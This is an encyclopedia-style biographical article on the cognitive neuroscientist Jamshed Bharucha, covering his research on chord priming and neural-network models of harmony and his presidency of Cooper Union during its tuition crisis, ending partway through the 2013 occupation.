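# Jamshed Bharucha: from music-cognition research to university leadership

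## Who is Jamshed Bharucha, and what did his experiments show about hearing music?

Jamshed Bharucha, born in Mumbai in 1956, is an Indian-American cognitive neuroscientist who has also led universities in the United States and India. He studies music cognition, or how the mind perceives, remembers and responds to music. Much of his research concerns what ordinary listeners know about harmony but cannot put into words. He tested that knowledge in listening experiments and modelled it with neural networks (computer models built from simple linked units), starting with MUSACT in 1987. He took his first administrative post in 1997, and administration became his main job in 2002. Bharucha's *Curriculum Vitae* gives the following dates.

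| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1982–83 | Research support technician, Cornell University |
| 1983–2002 | Dartmouth College: assistant professor, associate professor (1989), professor (1995), dean of the faculty of arts and sciences (2001–02) |
| 2002–11 | Provost (chief academic officer), Tufts University |
| 2011–15 | President, Cooper Union, New York |
| 2015–16 | Visiting scholar, Harvard Graduate School of Education |
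| 2016– | Distinguished Fellow, Dartmouth College |
| 2018–20 | Inaugural vice chancellor (working head), SRM University – AP, Amaravati |
| 2020–24 | Founding vice chancellor, Sai University, Chennai |

Bharucha trained as a violinist before he became a scientist. In 1973 he earned the Associate's Diploma in violin performance from Trinity College of Music, London, and he was later concertmaster of the Vassar College Orchestra. He graduated from Vassar in biopsychology in 1978. His first scientific paper appeared that year and described how enclosing cancer drugs in tiny fatty capsules makes them less toxic. He then took an MA in philosophy at Yale (1979) and a PhD in psychology at Harvard (1983).

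At Harvard he began working with Carol Krumhansl, a psychologist who had helped devise the standard way of measuring how well a note fits a key. By 1982 she was at Cornell, where he spent the last year of his doctorate. Dartmouth hired him in 1983. He was also consulting editor of the field's journal, *Music Perception*, from 1986, associate editor from 1992 and editor from 1994 to 1998. Some accounts give 1995 as the start of his editorship, possibly because the one editorial on his CV came out that year.

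### Notes, chords and keys

Western instruments divide the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones. Each semitone multiplies a note's frequency by the twelfth root of two, an increase of about 6 percent, so twelve semitones double it. Three semitones make a minor third, four a major third and seven a fifth. A chord is a group of notes that sound together. A major chord consists of a root note plus the notes four and seven semitones above it (C, E and G for C major). A minor chord has a root plus the notes three and seven semitones above it (C, E flat and G for C minor).

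A key is a set of seven of the twelve notes, organised around one of them, the tonic. Musicians call this organisation tonality, and its main psychological effect is that some notes and chords sound more stable than others. Bharucha and Stoeckig (1986), in *Reaction Time and Musical Expectancy*, define a stable chord as one that sounds final, or in no need of resolution. In the key of C, the chord of C sounds like an ending, while the chord of G sounds as if something still has to follow.

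Keys can be close or distant. A fifth above C is G, a fifth above G is D, and after twelve such steps the series returns to C. This is the circle of fifths. Neighbouring keys on the circle share six of their seven notes. G major, for example, differs from C major only in having an F sharp instead of an F. C major and F sharp major, on opposite sides, share only two notes. Neighbouring keys also share chords, and the C major chord belongs to the keys of C, F and G.

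All of this describes scales. In his early experiments, Bharucha investigated whether anything like it exists in the minds of listeners, including those who have never heard of the circle of fifths.

### How a key changes what chords sound like

In *Perceived Harmonic Structure of Chords in Three Related Musical Keys*, Krumhansl, Bharucha and Kessler (1982) asked listeners to judge pairs of chords from a major key, its relative minor (the minor key with the same basic notes) and the key a fifth above the major key. They turned the judgments into a map on which chords that sounded related lay close together. The chords with the main harmonic roles in the three keys clustered at the centre.

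The perceived association between two chords changes with the key suggested by their setting, although a map of this kind treats it as fixed. Krumhansl, Bharucha and Castellano (1982) showed this in *Key distance effects on perceived harmonic structure in music*, which reports two experiments that placed chords in settings suggesting different keys. They separated three effects of context, and the size of each depended on the distance between the key of the setting and the key the chords came from.

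Bharucha and Krumhansl extended this in a 1983 paper in *Cognition*, using judgments of relatedness and memory errors. In Bharucha and Stoeckig's summary of the findings, the closer a chord is to the key listeners have just been hearing, the more stable it sounds, and the more easily they confuse it in memory with a chord they did hear. Two chords also sound more closely related, and listeners confuse them more, when the more stable one comes second. In the key of C, the step from a foreign chord to the chord of C should therefore feel shorter than the same step backwards. An ordinary map can't show this difference, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. This is a good reason to look for a process behind the judgments, as Bharucha did in his later work.

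### North Indian music

In Western music, the stability of the notes, the chords that keys share and how often composers move between keys are correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them listeners rely on. North Indian classical music has no chords and rarely changes its tonic, so Castellano, Bharucha and Krumhansl used it to study the notes by themselves in *Tonal Hierarchies in the Music of North India* (1984).

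The music is built on rags, melodic frameworks that each draw their notes from a parent scale, called a *that*. Theorists arrange most of these parent scales on a circle where neighbours differ by one note, like the circle of fifths, except that every scale keeps the same tonic. The researchers chose ten rags and sixteen listeners. Eight had known Indian music since the age of twelve on average, and the other eight had almost no experience of it. For each rag, the listeners heard a section of a set composition, about a minute long, twice. Then, on every trial, they heard a short theme followed by a single note, and rated from 1 to 7 how well that note fitted. A drone on the tonic and the fifth sounded under the music but stopped before the test note.

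The two groups gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of .871 across the ten rags. Both rated the tonic highest and the fifth second, followed by the *vadi*, the note that each rag emphasises. Neither group favoured the *samvadi*, which theory treats as the most important note after the *vadi*. How long each note had sounded in the theme predicted the ratings about equally well for Indian (.828) and Western (.805) listeners.

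Ratings correlated more strongly with whether a note belonged to the parent scale for the Indian listeners (.832) than for the Western listeners (.740), a statistically reliable difference. The researchers also used each group's ratings to draw a map of the rags, which they compared with the theorists' circle. The fit was .953 for the Indian listeners and .650 for the Western listeners.

A newcomer to a musical style can learn within minutes which notes matter, apparently from how long they last, but takes much longer to learn the system of scales behind the style. I would not rely too much on the top of the hierarchy, though.

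The drone played the tonic and the fifth throughout, but the duration counts left it out, so repetition alone may explain much of these two notes' lead. The groups were also small. The Indian listeners heard ten hours of Western music a week and three of Indian music, so the comparison is between people who know both traditions and people who know one.

### Chord priming

Because ratings are slow and deliberate, Bharucha and Stoeckig measured reaction times to capture expectation as it happens. They found that hearing one chord makes a musically related chord quicker or easier to judge, an effect called chord priming.

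In the first of their three experiments, thirteen people heard one chord for three seconds, then another, and had to decide as fast as they could whether the second was major or minor. After C major, for instance, the related major chord was F and the unrelated one was F sharp. All thirteen recognised major chords faster when the chords were related to the first, by 176 milliseconds on average, and they made fewer errors. For minor chords the effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly.

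Bharucha and Stoeckig suspected that asking listeners whether a chord was major or minor biased their answers. Related chords sound more stable than unrelated ones, and major chords sound more stable than minor ones, so listeners would tend to call related chords major. Consistent with this, listeners called 54 percent of related chords major, against 38 percent of unrelated ones. The next two experiments therefore asked whether the second chord was in tune. In half of the trials, one of its notes was flat by an eighth-tone, a quarter of a semitone. Eleven of twelve listeners responded faster to in-tune major chords when they were related, and thirteen of fifteen did so with minor chords.

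Listeners were biased here too. They tended to answer "in tune" when the chord was related, and they were slower when a related chord was out of tune, so the advantage for in-tune chords comes partly from guessing. But they still responded faster to related chords when in-tune and out-of-tune chords were counted together, which guessing alone would not produce. The size of the effect did not correlate significantly with musical training, although the listeners in the tuning experiments ranged from people with no lessons to one with twenty years of them. This fits implicit learning, in which people absorb regularities from exposure without intending to and without being able to state them.

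Later studies have found the same basic effect. Tillmann, Janata and colleagues (2003), in *The Costs and Benefits of Tonal Centers for Chord Processing*, added a baseline of sequences with no clear key and again found faster responses to related chords. Other researchers have used a task that doesn't ask about harmony, in which listeners judge whether the last chord of a sung sequence is on the syllable "di" or "du". According to *Implicit Processing of Pitch in Postlingually Deafened Cochlear Implant Users* (2019), this method has shown priming in students with and without musical training, in six-year-olds, in patients with damage to the cerebellum and in people with amusia, a disorder of music perception.

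### Knowledge of harmony, or an echo in the ear?

The meaning of the effect is much less settled. C major shares a note with G major but not with F sharp major. Perhaps G major is easier to process after C major simply because the listener still remembers the shared note.

In 1987, Bharucha and Stoeckig tried to rule out the possibility that priming came from sounds the chords shared. They paired C major with B flat major, which belongs to a common key but has none of the same notes. In a further experiment, they removed a component of the sound that the two chords might still share. Priming still occurred, and for a long time this seemed a sufficient answer.

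Bigand, Delbé and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical evidence for musical syntax processing?*, re-examined the question with a computer model of short-term auditory memory. The model has no information about keys or chords. It converts a recording into simulated nerve signals, extracts the pitches (including low pitches that a chord implies without containing) and keeps two fading traces of them, one very brief and one longer. The correlation between the traces measures how much the newest sound resembles what came just before. The model reproduced the human pattern in all but two of the thirteen priming experiments the researchers simulated. Its successes included the 1987 controls, in which the resemblance remained even after shared frequencies were removed.

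One of the two failures is an experiment that Hasan Tekman and Bharucha published in 1998, which tested the explanations against each other. Listeners heard C major followed by either E major, which shares a note with C major but no key, or D major, which shares a key but no note. E major had the advantage when the second chord began 50 milliseconds after the first, but D major had it when the delay was half a second or more. The memory model predicts an advantage for E major at every delay.

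The other is a study from Bigand's own group, *Sensory versus cognitive components in harmonic priming* (2003), in which the less related chord shared more notes with the preceding music. Harmonic relatedness still had a stronger effect than shared notes at 300 and 150 milliseconds per chord. At 75 milliseconds, it had a competing effect only for people who had started the session at slower speeds. *Repetition priming* reports a result that is hard to explain with the echo theory. Hearing the same chord twice helped listeners no more than hearing a related one first, although the theory implies that repetition should help more.

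Bigand and colleagues caution that the two failures might only mean that their model is incomplete. Even so, the experiments that can distinguish between the two explanations mostly favour learned harmony, except at very short delays. Most of the other experiments, including Bharucha's first ones, fail to distinguish between them. Two of Bigand's colleagues on the 2014 paper, Barbara Tillmann and Marc Leman, had earlier worked with Bharucha on the brain-imaging study described next, and Tillmann had been his postdoctoral fellow.

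### A map of keys in the brain

In *The Cortical Topography of Tonal Structures Underlying Western Music*, Janata, Birk and colleagues (2002) looked for the part of the brain that tracks musical key. Bharucha, the team member furthest along in his career, was the last of six authors. *Science* published the paper on 13 December 2002, though his CV and Dartmouth College's *Jamshed J. Bharucha* page date it to 2003.

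Eight listeners each had three sessions, about a week apart, of functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. All had between 7 and 19 years of musical training, according to the study's *Supporting Online Material*. In the scanner they heard a melody that passed through all 24 major and minor keys. In some runs they listened for notes played on a flute instead of the usual clarinet, and in others for notes that did not fit the key. By using two tasks, the researchers could separate activity that followed the key from activity that came from the task.

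The team represented the melody at each moment as a position on a doughnut-shaped surface, on which related major and minor keys lie near each other. A neural network model supplied the melody's changing position, and the researchers searched for brain activity that varied with it. They found such activity most consistently in the rostromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead. Different spots within this area responded to different groups of keys.

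The same spots tracked the melody in all three sessions, but surprisingly, a spot that followed one group of keys one week could follow another group the next. Janata and colleagues proposed that the brain represents keys relative to one another, without a fixed place for each, which would help explain why we recognize a tune when it is played in a different key.

The evidence for the tracking is stronger than the evidence for the rearrangement. Every spot in the analysis had to follow the melody in all three sessions. A change in a spot's preferred keys could reflect a real reorganisation or noise in estimating the preference, and with only eight listeners it is hard to tell which. *Brain Networks That Track Musical Structure*, a later discussion of the same imaging work, also stresses that the areas researchers observe depend on the task and on the methods they use to describe it.

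Evidence from brain damage gives some support to the idea that knowledge of keys lies outside the hearing areas. Janata and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Mark Tramo, Bharucha and Frank Musiek of which abilities remain after damage to the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain. Judging consonance requires an intact auditory cortex, but expectations based on key can survive damage to it.

### The minor third in sad speech

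Bharucha's most widely reported experiment has held up least well. He and Meagan Curtis, at Tufts, tested whether the minor third, an interval that Western listeners associate with sadness, also occurs in sad speech. Nine actresses spoke two-syllable phrases in four emotional tones. Scientific American's *Music and speech share a code for communicating sadness* gives "let's go" and "come here" as examples. The abstract of the 2010 paper, reprinted in Language Log's *Sadness in speech*, reports that the two main pitches of the sad phrases tended to be about a minor third apart. Listeners then rated the recordings for emotion, and the minor third was the most reliable cue to sadness among the many acoustic features analysed. Curtis and Bharucha concluded that music and the voice share a code for sadness.

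Other work at the time pointed in a similar direction. Daniel Bowling and colleagues found that major thirds were much more common relative to minor thirds in excited speech than in subdued speech, according to Physics Today's *musicality of speech changes with mood* (2010). Their claim is less specific, however, and concerns excitement rather than sadness.

Buxó-Lugo and Slevc (2021) tested this directly in *Do minor thirds characterize the prosody of sad speech?*. They analysed 1,436 recordings of 24 actors speaking two neutral sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in eight emotional tones, and measured the pitch step between each syllable and the next. Falling minor thirds made up 8.0 percent of the steps in sad speech, compared with 22.0 percent for falling steps of one semitone and 19.1 percent for no change in pitch. Falling minor thirds were more common in happy, angry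 and disgusted speech than in sad speech. No other interval marked a particular emotion either, though a sharp rise of no specific size at the end of a sentence signalled surprise.

This test used longer speech instead of exactly repeating the 2010 study, and Buxó-Lugo and Slevc think the difference matters. An actor can show sadness in a whole sentence through pauses, loudness and a flat delivery, but has few options with only "okay" and may borrow from music, in effect singing the word. On that view, the 2010 result can be correct for short phrases and still be weak evidence of how sad people normally talk.

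The minor third also has many cheerful uses. Buxó-Lugo and Slevc cite research that found it in calls such as "Dinner!" and in knock-knock jokes. In a 2011 interview, Bronski's *Jamshed Bharucha '78*, Bharucha gave the example of the "na na na na" that children use to taunt each other. None of these is sad, so the interval cannot convey sadness by itself.

The most recent evidence is slight but tends to support Bharucha. In April 2026 Language Log, a linguistics blog, published an analysis of recordings of ten poems by a single reader. The pitches the reader used most often were a minor third apart in three of the five sad poems and in none of the five happy ones. The blogger did the exercise "just for fun", chose the poems by his own sense of their mood, and said he had not controlled for factors including poem length and sentence structure.

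## How did he model music with neural networks, and what has he said about machine intelligence?

Bharucha's early experiments had shown that the order of two chords changes how closely related they sound, which no map of fixed distances can represent. *MUSACT* (Bharucha, 1987) replaced such a map with a network of notes, chords and keys through which activation spreads.

### How MUSACT works

MUSACT has three layers of units: 12 for the notes of the octave, 24 for the major and minor chords, and 12 for the major keys. Links join each note to the six chords that contain it, and each chord to the three major keys it belongs to. Activation travels along these links in both directions. The network contains no rules about which chord should follow which.

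When a chord sounds, its three notes activate the chord units, which activate the key units, which send activation back down to the chords. On each cycle, every unit adds up the latest changes in its neighbours, each multiplied by the strength of the link. Bharucha set the links between major chords and keys at 0.244, those between minor chords and keys at 0.22, and those between notes and chords at 0.0122. Because these strengths are small, the changes die away and the network settles within about 50 cycles. The much stronger links between chords and keys largely determine the final pattern of activation.

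When the input is a C major chord (C, E, G), the E major unit receives some activation on the first cycle because E major (E, G sharp, B) shares a note with C major. The D major unit receives none because D major (D, F sharp, A) shares no notes with C major. But C major and D major both belong to the key of G, whereas C major and E major have no major key in common. Once activation reaches the key units, G becomes strongly active and passes activation down to D major. With Bharucha's link strengths, the first activation to return from the key units gives D major nearly twice as much as E major. E major still has more activation in total at that point, but D major overtakes it after more cycles.

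Once the network settles, activation falls steadily with distance from C around the circle of fifths, and F sharp major has the least. Bharucha treated a chord unit's activation as a measure of how strongly a listener expects that chord.

Some of the network's behavior surprised him. The C major chord has equally strong links to the keys of C, F and G, yet C ends up most active, followed by F and then G. The chord is the tonic in C, the dominant (the chord built on the fifth note of the scale) in F, and the subdominant (built on the fourth) in G, and music theory ranks these roles in the same order. An F major chord followed by a G major chord also makes C the most active key, although the C major chord has not sounded. The ranking of the three keys is somewhat fragile, because G ends up above F if the root of each chord has a stronger link than its other notes.

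In a sequence, activation left over from earlier chords adds to that of the next. After each chord, a unit's activation is

input from the chord + changes summed over all cycles + previous activation × (1 − *d*)^*t*

where *t* is the time since the previous chord ended and *d* is the rate of decay. Bharucha set *d* at 0.3, so 70 percent remains after one unit of time. This is how the model accounts for the effect of order. A passage in C leaves the C major unit more active than the F major unit. Bharucha took a listener's rating of two chords to be the activation of the second one, so F followed by C scores higher than C followed by F, even though every link is equally strong in both directions.

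MUSACT mainly models what Bharucha called schematic expectations, which come from knowing a style. He distinguished these from veridical expectations, which come from knowing a particular piece. In a deceptive cadence, for example, the dominant leads to the chord on the sixth note of the scale instead of the tonic. Someone who knows the piece well expects that chord, but their knowledge of the style still leads them to expect the tonic. Bharucha offered this distinction to explain how familiar music can still violate our expectations, a puzzle he credited to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

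### Testing the prediction

Many theories predict that related chords prime each other. MUSACT makes the more unusual prediction that a chord that sounds similar to the prime is primed more strongly at first, while a chord that shares a key with it is primed more strongly later. Tekman and Bharucha (1998) tested this in *Implicit knowledge versus psychoacoustic similarity in priming of chords* and found the predicted reversal between 50 and 500 milliseconds.

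This is the best evidence for MUSACT, because the model predicted a reversal that few people would have guessed. It did not predict when the reversal would happen, because its cycles have no fixed length in milliseconds. Any switching point would have fitted the model as long as the order was right.

Granot and Hai (2009), in *Electrophysiological evidence for a two-stage process underlying single chord priming*, looked for the same process in nonmusicians' brain responses. They used target chords one, two and four steps from the first chord around the circle of fifths, and compared three explanations: similarity of sound, a shared key and distance around the circle. As their title indicates, they too concluded that priming has two stages.

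### Learning harmony from exposure

Bharucha wired MUSACT by hand, using music theory. Untrained listeners must somehow acquire the same knowledge. Tillmann, Bharucha and Bigand (2000) built a network that learns it without being given correct answers, described in *Implicit Learning of Tonality*.

Their network also has three layers, with 12 input units for notes, a grid of 36 units above them and a grid of 16 at the top. All the connections start with random strengths. When a chord arrives, each unit in the first grid adds up its input, and the most active unit wins. The learning rule then strengthens the winner's connections to the notes in the chord and weakens its other connections, which makes it more likely to win the next time that chord arrives. Units near the winner learn too, but this neighbourhood shrinks during training until only the winner learns, so the grid first takes on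 a rough overall order and then fills in the detail.

In the first phase of training, the network received the 12 major and 12 minor chords one at a time, and units in the first grid came to specialise in single chords. In the second phase, it received sets of six chords from the same key, and units in the top grid came to specialise in keys. Chords that share notes ended up next to each other, and the keys ended up in the order of the circle of fifths. The correlation between distance on the grid and similarity of the input was .69 for chords and .95 for keys.

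The researchers repeated the training with more realistic material. They composed ten seven-chord sequences in which chords occurred about as often as they do in Western music, and transposed them to all twelve keys. This time the network learned to weight some chords more heavily than others. A key's connection to its tonic chord had a strength of .663, compared with .542 for the dominant, .34 for the subdominant and only .08 for the chord on the third note. In another variation, the input included the fainter pitches that a chord implies as well as the notes it contains. This changed the early activation but made little difference once the network had settled.

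Given a single chord, all four versions of the trained network settled into nearly the same pattern as MUSACT, with correlations from .971 to .999. Tillmann and colleagues then gave one version the chords from earlier experiments with people, and it reproduced the relatedness ratings, the memory errors and the reversal between E major and D major. In another of these experiments, eight-chord sequences all ended on the same two chords, and the first six determined whether the last chord was the tonic or the subdominant. Listeners responded faster to the last chord when it was the tonic, and the network also activated it more.

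The network learned which chords belong together without a teacher, but the researchers chose its structure and simplified its training data. They gave it one layer for chords and one for keys, and trained it on chords already sorted by key, with no minor keys, rhythm or changes of key within a sequence. After training, they also adjusted the balance between the layers so that the learned connections between chords and keys would outweigh the sound itself. The late advantage of D major over E major depends on those connections.

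### The memory objection

Tillmann and Bigand, with colleagues, later made the strongest case against this account with a short-term memory model that reproduced the results of several experiments, including the eight-chord one. MUSACT's early cycles already reflect similarity of sound, so the dispute is about the later cycles, in which learned knowledge takes over. If fading memories of sound can explain the same results, the later cycles may be unnecessary.

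Bigand and colleagues also point out that reordering the chords in a sequence hardly changes priming, whereas scrambling a sentence disrupts the priming of words. This is a good argument against treating harmony as a kind of grammar, but a weaker one against MUSACT, which adds up fading activation and represents order only by giving recent chords more weight.

The memory model's results also depend on how quickly its two traces fade. The researchers tried 25 rates for each trace. In one of the brain-response studies they simulated, about half of the combinations favoured the memory explanation and the rest contradicted it. Nobody knows which rates are right for human listeners.

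Bigand and colleagues attributed the model's two failures partly to unusual music, and they expected the model to do better with realistic music. One failure involved isolated pairs of chords, and the other involved sequences composed to avoid the tonic.

Cheung, Harrison and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (2024), using 30 chord progressions from American pop hits. Twenty-five listeners, about half of them musicians, rated how surprising the chords were as they heard them. The researchers compared the ratings with four models, including the memory model used by Bigand's group and a statistical model that had learned which chords tend to follow which from a large collection of pop songs. Learned expectations and the sound itself each explained part of the ratings that the other did not, but learned expectations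 explained more than twice as much of the variation in surprise.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that memory for sound is enough, and it comes from the kind of music that should have suited the memory model. It supports MUSACT less strongly, because MUSACT was not one of the four models. Each chord also lasted 2.4 seconds, well beyond the point at which Tekman and Bharucha found that learned relationships take over, so the experiment can't show what happens in the first tenth of a second.

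Newer models learn from recordings instead of lists of notes or chords. *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio* (2025) describes a model that predicts the next moment of sound and measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the sound that followed. This measure falls when music repeats, and it helps predict listeners' electrical brain responses to songs.

*MEX* (Bjare, Bouquillard and colleagues, 2026) turned tests of this sort into a standard set for models of musical expectation. The tests measure whether surprise falls with repetition, peaks at the boundaries between sections, agrees with an established model of melody and predicts brain responses. Bjare and colleagues credit the 2000 network with showing that a model can learn tonal structure from exposure alone, which encouraged the statistical approach they use.

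Neither work includes chord priming, so neither shows whether a current model would favour E major early and D major late. Bjare and colleagues' two baseline models would be poorly suited to testing the early effect, because they divide sound into 11 frames a second, or about 90 milliseconds each, and that effect appeared at a delay of 50 milliseconds.

### His contact with artificial intelligence

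Bharucha wrote the MUSACT paper at Carnegie Mellon University, a centre of AI research, where he spent a sabbatical in 1986. In it he thanks James McClelland, a leader of the 1980s revival of neural networks, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, for discussions. He also thanks Katherine Olney, who worked on early versions of the program.

Two years later he and Olney published "Tonal cognition and artificial intelligence", the only publication on his CV with "artificial intelligence" in its title. The subtitle, "Priming studies and connectionist modeling", links it to his work on human listeners.

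He also taught the subject, and the CV lists an undergraduate course at Dartmouth called Modeling Cognition with Neural Nets and guest lectures in the computer science department's artificial intelligence course. With Sean Nolan he developed DartNet, a program for simulating neural networks on Macintosh computers. DartNet used backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. Modern AI systems also learn this way, but the 2000 network did not because nobody gave it correct answers.

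All of this work concerns how networks learn and what they can explain about people. Bharucha comes closest to a general thesis in the MUSACT paper, where he argues that musical understanding may require only general principles of cognition, applied to the regularities in the music around us, rather than a special faculty. His claim is about human minds, and it leaves open whether a machine that learned the same regularities would understand music.

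### The alignment of brain states

Bharucha later became interested in how people's mental states come to match, for instance through music. He called this "alignment of brain states", a phrase unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In a 2007 lecture at Cambridge, he called these states "non-propositional", meaning that they are not statements that could be true or false. He developed the idea in a 2011 chapter with Meagan Curtis and Kaivon Paroo.

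He gave it a much wider scope in a short essay for Edge, a website that put an annual question to scientists and writers. The question for 2009 was *What Will Change Everything?*, and in *The Synchronization of Brains* he answered that understanding how brains synchronise would change everything.

He argues that belonging to a group requires its members' brain states to align. These states align through language, facial expressions, gestures, tone of voice and music, which synchronises emotion, movement and the recognition of patterns. The content may hardly matter, since a shared ritual or song can bind a group without being useful in itself. Alignment makes cooperation possible, but in the extreme it becomes herding. His examples are the financial bubble that had just burst, in which investors and regulators ignored contrary information, and countries at war, where loyalty and conformity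 overwhelm reason. He thought the conditions under which some people resist the herd also deserved study.

Technology extends the reach of these effects. He writes that a hit song aligns millions of people who will never meet, and he expected brain prostheses and other artificial interfaces to add to the effect. He also thought that research on synchronisation would guide technologies to "spread knowledge, shape attitudes, elicit emotions, and stimulate action", and that leaders would use them either to improve people's lives or to consolidate power. In the essay he warns about people who use technology to control others, but he does not discuss machines that think or have aims of their own.

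Its weakest evidence is mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Bharucha called them the "hot recent discovery" and suggested that they enable mimicry and empathy. Researchers first found them in monkeys and still dispute whether they explain empathy in people.

His forecast of a surge of research has held up better, and laboratories now often record two or more brains at once. But similar activity in two brains may only mean that both people are hearing the same song. His essay includes a similar case, in which daylight sets the body clocks of many animals without communication between them. To show that synchronisation creates cohesion, researchers have to vary how closely people are synchronised and then observe how they treat each other. In experiments, people who move or sing in time have often cooperated more afterwards. This supports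 the social half of his argument, but because the experiments alter behaviour, they don't show whether matching brain states cause the cooperation.

### Machines that think

Edge's annual question for 2015 was *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* Bharucha is not in its list of contributors, and his CV lists no essay for it. The other two Edge essays on the CV are "The globalization of higher education" and "Stretching your mind".

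Bharucha's CV, which runs to 2024, lists no article or talk with AI risk or AI alignment in its title. He may have mentioned either subject in passing, but there is no known statement by him on them, and his models of how people hear music do not imply a position.

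## How did he become a university president, and what happened at Cooper Union?

Bharucha moved into administration gradually, while still running experiments. Dartmouth appointed him associate dean for the social sciences in 1997, deputy provost in 2000 and dean of the faculty in 2001. As dean he hoped to enlarge a faculty of 580, but only modestly, because each new position cost $2 million to $2.5 million to fund, according to The Dartmouth's *Bharucha details future plans* (2001). He also welcomed a Mellon Foundation grant to hire postdoctoral fellows in the humanities and social sciences.

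He left after one year as dean and started as provost of Tufts on 1 August 2002, as the same student newspaper reported in *Bharucha to leave for Tufts* (2002). He wanted students across Tufts' eight schools to feel that they belonged to one university, and he wanted more undergraduates to do research, according to The Tufts Daily's *Provost who leads by example finishes 'freshman' year* (2003). His initiatives over the next nine years included the Summer Scholars programme and a series of University Seminars, both mentioned in Tufts Now's *Jamshed Bharucha to Lead Cooper Union* (2011). He became Cooper Union's twelfth president on 1 July 2011.

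### A free college with a large debt

Cooper Union is a college of art, architecture and engineering in Manhattan, with about 1,000 students. The industrialist Peter Cooper founded it in 1859 to educate working-class New Yorkers and endowed it with real estate. Its official tuition was $38,500 a year by 2013, but it gave every undergraduate a full-tuition scholarship. Kaminer (2013) reported in the New York Times that some students paid in the early years, but no undergraduate had done so for more than a century.

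The college's main asset is the land under the Chrysler Building, a gift from Cooper's family in 1902. The college pays no property tax on the land and also receives the equivalent of the skyscraper's property tax, which would otherwise go to the city, according to Vilensky's *New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman Is Investigating Cooper Union* (2015).

Published figures for this income seem to conflict. In Trust's *Attorney general warns trustees of investigation* puts it at $27 million a year, due to rise to $32.5 million in 2018. But Student Activism's *A New Cooper Union* (2015), a campaigning blog post, has it more than tripling to $32.5 million. The most likely explanation is that the $27 million includes the tax payments and the $32.5 million is rent alone. That would fit the trustees' description of the 2018 rent increase as dramatic.

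The decisions that caused the crisis predated Bharucha's presidency. In 2006, under his predecessor George Campbell, the college borrowed $175 million from the insurer MetLife, mostly for a new academic building, and put up the Chrysler land as security. The loan had a 30-year term at 5.75 percent, so the interest alone came to about $10 million a year. James Stewart reported in the New York Times in 2015 that the penalty for early repayment was too high for the college to get out of the loan.

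New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, later investigated the loan, and Drogin (2025), in *Early 21st Century (2000-2024)*, reproduces an abridged version of his findings. The college had counted on four things, and none of them happened:

- It would cut spending more than it ever had in its modern history. The administration dropped its plan for a 10 percent cut in less than a year.
- It would gain about $6 million a year in tax benefits from two other properties.
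- Donors would give at least $40 million for the building over five years, well beyond what the college had shown it could raise.
- Its investments would earn 7 percent a year. The college had borrowed $35 million more than it needed in order to invest it, and lost the money.

Campbell's contract also gave him $175,000 if the new building was built and another $175,000 for leasing out one of the other properties. He pressed the board to approve the plan. In 2008 he told the New York Times that the college had balanced its budget for the first time in 25 years. But Schneiderman found that it had run a $10 million operating deficit and covered it with the loan.

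Campbell told Vilensky that there had been no wrongdoing and that the bonus amounted to deferred pay. He opposed the later decision to charge tuition and thought the college could sell the Chrysler land instead.

### From disclosure to tuition

Bharucha said that after his appointment was announced but before he arrived, he realised that the deficit was twice the figure he had heard. At his first board meeting as president, the college's investment advisers estimated that the money available to cover deficits would last two or three years, so students who had just started might not have been able to graduate.

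He made the problem public in the autumn of 2011. "I'm saying the institution is going down," he told a group of alumni, according to Iyer's *Save Cooper Union*, an essay on a campaign website. He also told them he hoped tuition would be the last resort. The following spring, the estimated deficit was $16.5 million (Mazelis, 2012, *New York City's Cooper Union to begin charging tuition for graduate students*), equal to nearly a quarter of the college's $70 million in audited operating expenses for the 2011 fiscal year.

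Two task forces looked for new revenue and savings. In a letter of 24 April 2012, *Update from President Bharucha*, he announced about $4 million in cuts, mostly to administration, and new programmes that would charge fees, including master's degrees. Undergraduates entering in 2012 and 2013 would still get full scholarships. He also pledged 5 percent of his base salary to the Annual Fund, which collects donations for running costs.

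Donors gave the fund a record $3.1 million that year, up 41 percent, according to Cooper Union's *Jamshed Bharucha Speeches & Announcements*. But the increase was only about $900,000.

Bharucha then asked each school's faculty to propose ways of raising revenue. In *A Report on the Planning for the Future of The Cooper Union* (2012), he wrote that the engineering and architecture faculties submitted reports that December, while the art faculty reaffirmed the college's mission and promised a statement later. Kaminer reported that the art school refused to comply and that the administration withheld early acceptance letters from the art school's applicants in response. The art faculty adopted a set of proposals in March 2013.

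The trustees voted in April 2013 to charge undergraduates tuition. Their chairman, Mark Epstein, announced the decision on Tuesday 23 April in Cooper Union's *Announcement from the Board of Trustees introducing tuition* (2013) and said the vote had taken place the week before. Washington Square News (2013) gives the date of the vote as 21 April, which was a Sunday. The abridged version of Schneiderman's findings puts the vote in 2014, apparently because the board confirmed its decision that January.

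Starting in autumn 2014, new undergraduates would receive a half-tuition scholarship instead of a full one, so those who could afford it would pay up to about $20,000 a year. The board promised to cover the other half for students eligible for Pell Grants, federal grants for students from low-income families. Students already enrolled would pay nothing.

The college's consultants had advised against cutting the scholarship by more than 25 percent, because a larger cut would weaken the applicant pool and lead students to expect costly amenities. Epstein replied that a smaller cut would have forced the college to charge everyone, with no sliding scale. According to Kaminer's source, the decision to charge tuition passed by a significant margin, and nobody voted against the final plan. The five trustees and officers who represented the alumni association also accepted it as the "option of last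 resort" in a letter from the Cooper Union Alumni Association (2013).

### The occupation and the second vote

In May students occupied Bharucha's office. They stayed for 65 days, according to Splinter's *Cooper Union Will Jamshed Bharucha Go Quietly*, a hostile commentary. Some students and staff reported minor injuries after an attempt to seal off the area, and some of the hired guards turned out to be carrying concealed guns. Bharucha said he had not known about the guns and that guards would no longer carry them. In Cooper Union (2013), his message to the college on 11 May, he called the students' feelings understandable and conceded that some people disliked his decisions or his style.

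He also agreed to let a working group of trustees, faculty, staff, students and alumni look for alternatives. Schneiderman found that the group was refused information and had seven weeks to solve a problem nearly seven years old. When the group proposed a way to keep the college tuition-free, the members Bharucha had appointed wrote a minority report that undermined the proposal.

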